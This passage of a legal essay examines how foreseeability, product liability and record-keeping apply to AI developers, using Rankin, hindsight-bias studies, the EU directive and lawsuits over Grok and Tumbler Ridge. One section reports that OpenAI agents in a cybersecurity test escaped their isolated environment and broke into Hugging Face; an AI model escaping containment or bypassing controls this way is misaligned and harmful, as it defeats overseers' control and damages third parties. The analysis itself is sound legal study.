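The relationship between the parties may matter just as much. The majority refused to compare the garage to a bar. A bar must take steps to prevent harm by drunk customers, partly because it has a contract with them and earns more by serving them too much, whereas a garage earns nothing from car thieves. A company that runs a chatbot looks more like the bar, because it has an account for each user, often a monthly payment, and a record of what the user typed. A company whose model strangers have downloaded looks more like the garage,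 although it chose to make the model available to them.

A crime by the injured person does not cancel the duty either. The majority noted that courts instead reduce the person's compensation, as the jury did when it reduced the boy's by 10%.

The comparison with *Rankin* is limited because the AI Act's duty to look for harms applies even if nobody gets hurt. A developer could win a case like *Rankin* and still have broken the Act by never looking. *Rankin* also concerned physical injury, whereas a rejected job applicant's loss is mostly economic, and Canadian courts are much more reluctant to compensate economic loss in negligence claims.

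### What knowing the outcome does to people's judgment

Karakatsanis warned courts not to judge foreseeability with "20/20 hindsight". Experiments suggest that this is hard to avoid.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, gave people parallel evidence about a city and a river. Some had to decide, before any flood, whether the city should pay a drawbridge operator through the winter to reduce the risk of flooding. Others learned that a flood had damaged a neighbour's property and had to decide whether the city had been negligent in not paying for an operator. Participants were to treat the precaution as justified if the probability of a flood was above 10%.

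| When people judged the precaution | Share who thought the city should take it, or should have taken it |
|---|---|
| Before any flood | 24% |
| After a flood | 57% |
| After a flood, with an instruction to guard against hindsight | 56% |

If a city had done what three in four people recommended beforehand, most of the people judging it afterwards would have ruled against it. The instruction made almost no difference.

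The participants did not deliberate as a real jury would, so actual verdicts may differ. Leaving the decision to a judge would not necessarily help, because Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, found hindsight bias in a study of 167 US federal magistrate judges. LaBine and LaBine (1996), in *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias*, asked people to judge a therapist who was treating a potentially dangerous patient. Those who learned that the patient had become violent rated the violence as more foreseeable, and the therapist's actions as less reasonable, than those who did not.

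AI companies that review suspicious accounts face much the same problem as the therapist. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company flags 10,000 accounts a year for violent content and that two of the users later attack someone. When an employee reviews one of these files, the risk is on average 1 in 5,000. A juror sees only an attacker's file, and every line looks like a warning. The juror may still be right that the company should have acted, because some files are much more alarming than others. But to know, the juror needs to compare the file with a sample of the other 9,998.

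### When software counts as a defective product

In the EU, an injured person often does not have to argue about carelessness. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, and it applies to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

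The directive covers software, and its recitals treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. They exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, as EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* shows. According to the legal publisher Lexis+, claimants do not need to prove negligence. Lexis+ expects the directive to be the main EU standard for AI product liability for the foreseeable future, because the European Commission withdrew a separate AI liability proposal in February 2025.

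A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use when deciding this. The Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, referred to "reasonably foreseeable use and misuse". Legislators removed "misuse" from the article but partly restored it in a recital, under which foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. The recital's examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the predictable behaviour of children.

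A nurse might enter a child's weight in pounds into a dosing tool that expects kilograms. This mistake is a lapse of concentration, so a court could find the tool defective for accepting an implausible weight without querying it. A warning in the manual would not necessarily protect the developer, because under the recitals a developer also cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

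Deliberate abuse is a harder case because it is difficult to describe a fraudster's use of a product as "not unreasonable". But if a product is defective and a third party's act also contributed to the damage, that act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. So if a criminal exploits a security hole in the dosing tool and harms a patient, the developer cannot reduce the compensation it owes the patient by blaming the criminal.

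The directive also extends the period over which courts judge a product. They normally judge a product such as a ladder as of the moment the manufacturer puts it on the market. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after that, for example by updating its software, they judge it as of the moment that control ends. A developer that learns of a dangerous misuse in the second year and could fix it with an update therefore cannot rely on what was foreseeable at launch.

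A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. This is much harder than proving that a competent developer would have missed it. Member states may restrict the defence.

The directive defines damage more narrowly, as death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss are not enough by themselves. The directive would therefore do little for an applicant whom a hiring tool ranked unfairly, or for a grandmother tricked by a cloned voice into sending money.

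### When the developer must hand over its records

Injured people rarely have the evidence to prove that software was defective. The directive lets them ask the court for the developer's evidence once they have presented enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible. The developer must then disclose the relevant evidence it has, within what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

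If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the developer has to prove otherwise. The same presumption applies if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of damage. Article 9 of the AI Act is probably such a requirement, so once it applies, a developer that skipped the assessment may have to prove that its product was safe. The child's family could get the test results from the developer, but the nurse's employer might not.

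### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women, and some of children, so that they appeared in bikinis or sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

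Much was known before the harm happened. In August 2025 a journalist at The Verge had reported that xAI's video tool made topless clips of Taylor Swift. xAI's own terms already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, so the company had presumably considered that use. The claim against the garage failed because the foreseeable misuse was not sufficiently connected to the further injury. No such connection is needed here, because the non-consensual image is itself the harm.

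Regulators asked what the companies had assessed. On January 12, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X, partly into whether it had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service. Two weeks later the European Commission began investigating, among other things, whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's functions before introducing them and had sent the Commission a report. Canada's privacy commissioner extended an existing investigation of X to cover the images. None of these steps was a finding that anyone broke the law.

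Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors made by Grok, and suggested that adversarial prompts sometimes produced unexpected results. X first restricted image generation to paying customers, then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. These restrictions make it harder to argue that X could not have acted earlier, though the right restriction is easier to identify after a scandal. The EU's later ban on nudification systems makes foreseeability and safeguards an explicit part of the test.

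### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and brother at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. By September, at least 37 victims, relatives and witnesses had sued OpenAI in California, according to *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026). The province also sued the company later that month.

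OpenAI has admitted that it banned the attacker's ChatGPT account because of how she used it. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that she then opened a second one. The ban came in June 2025, after she repeatedly described gun violence. The Wall Street Journal reported that employees discussed whether to call the police and the company decided not to, according to a summary on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

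British Columbia also alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The province relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true.

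OpenAI denies that it had a duty to warn anyone, arguing that it is not in the position of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively, and says ChatGPT refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. IT之家 reported that OpenAI says her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90% after she complained about the newer version and said she would switch to other AI tools.

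Both sides can use the roughly 1,800 refusals as evidence. One can argue that a safeguard was working, and the other that OpenAI's systems had detected something wrong each time. Refusing each request separately does not address repeated attempts by the same person.

This case also differs from the garage's because OpenAI knew of warning signs of violence, the same kind of harm that followed. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That is harder to argue about someone whose account the company had already banned, although knowing that a user writes about violence is different from knowing that she will attack a school.

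In September, OpenAI asked for the Tumbler Ridge cases to go to British Columbia, arguing that they raise issues of the province's law and public policy. Courts there would have to follow *Rankin*. OpenAI might well lose on foreseeability there but still win on whether it had a duty to warn, because the Canadian majority was reluctant to impose positive duties without a special relationship.

The public dispute is mostly about how OpenAI handled one account, not about any assessment before release. But a developer can decide before launch who reviews such accounts and what evidence justifies calling the police. It can also plan how to detect banned users who open a second account, since this is a highly foreseeable form of misuse.

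### California's suit over the July break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, the state alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

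OpenAI acknowledged in August that the models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them. California alleges that OpenAI also ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks, misled the public about its precautions, and failed to follow its own policies. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators losing control of agents in more than 80 incidents, though it had publicly disclosed only 27.

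How well the figure of 80 supports foreseeability depends on when the incidents happened and when OpenAI learned of them. An incident that OpenAI knew about in June should have changed how it ran the July test. One that happened in September, or that OpenAI discovered only then, shows a continuing problem but not what anyone could have predicted in July. The alleged signs in the weeks before the attack are much better evidence, if California can prove them.

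OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is a poor argument against foreseeability, because if every major lab has identified the problem, a competent developer should be looking for it. It may still be a fair complaint about selective enforcement.

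California is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not for negligence, so the court may never apply a test like the one in *Rankin*. The state is seeking civil penalties, the surrender of profits and court orders to change OpenAI's practices.

The break-in also shows that assessing harm just before release can be too late. These models were not public, and the harm came from a test of what they could do. A developer therefore needs to assess dangerous tests before running them.

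### Does a dated assessment help or hurt the developer?

An assessment that a developer wrote before release can become evidence for either side.

| Type of case | How it can help the developer | How it can help the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian negligence claim | Shows that a competent search found no sign of this kind of harm, or that the safeguards were reasonable | Supplies the specific warning that was missing in *Rankin* |
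| Canadian regulatory offence | Supports a due diligence defence | Shows that the developer knew of the problem and left it alone |
| EU product liability claim | Helps to rebut a presumption that the product was defective | Shows that the use was foreseeable and that a safer design existed |

For regulatory offences, Canadian courts have allowed a due diligence defence, like the one in Bill C-34, since *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie* (1978). The defendant has to prove that it took care, which is difficult without records. The garage owner swore that he had checked the Camry that evening, but at least six witnesses gave inconsistent evidence and the jury rejected his account. If he had checked it, a dated log would have been better evidence than his memory.

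Under EU product liability law, a developer who follows every step of a good procedure can still be liable for harm caused by a defective product.

A frank record of how a company weighed risks can also count against it in court. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?*, Viscusi (2000) gave almost 500 people eligible for US juries cases about companies that had decided against a safety measure. Participants tended to punish companies more if they had weighed costs against lives beforehand. A developer that has written down that an interview is worth €4,000 should expect that figure to come up in court.

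Suppose a group of rejected applicants sued the developer of the hypothetical hiring tool. Their lawyer would read out the entry on unread rejections, including the admission that the improvement after the safeguard could be due to chance. The developer would cite the rest of the entry, which shows that it limited the release because of that uncertainty, set up daily alerts, and had its head of safety overrule its head of sales. British Columbia alleges roughly the opposite about OpenAI.

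The file would no longer help the developer once it learned, in the second month, that recruiters at 11 employers were using a browser extension to get around the safeguard. The record would show that the developer responded if it blocked the extension, warned the employers and reopened the assessment, but would prove that it knew about the workaround if it did nothing until the end of the trial period.

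Writing nothing down, which some developers will consider safer, may help in a negligence case, but it leaves a company with little evidence if it needs a due diligence defence. It will also become riskier in the EU once Article 9 applies, because a court may presume a defect from the missing assessment. Developers also cannot count on keeping their other records private. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that, according to British Columbia's attorney general, OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chats. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a US judge ordered OpenAI on December 3 to unseal them with only narrow redactions.

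Legislators could make companies less afraid to write down risks by keeping assessments out of court. US federal courts already bar claimants from using a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, which gives companies less reason to delay repairs. But an assessment written before the harm is often the best evidence of what a company knew. For example, Florida accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. If that is true, a rule keeping such warnings out of court would protect the company that suppressed them. A judge could instead tell jurors that writing down a risk is not an admission of carelessness, although the flood experiment gives little reason to think they could follow that instruction.
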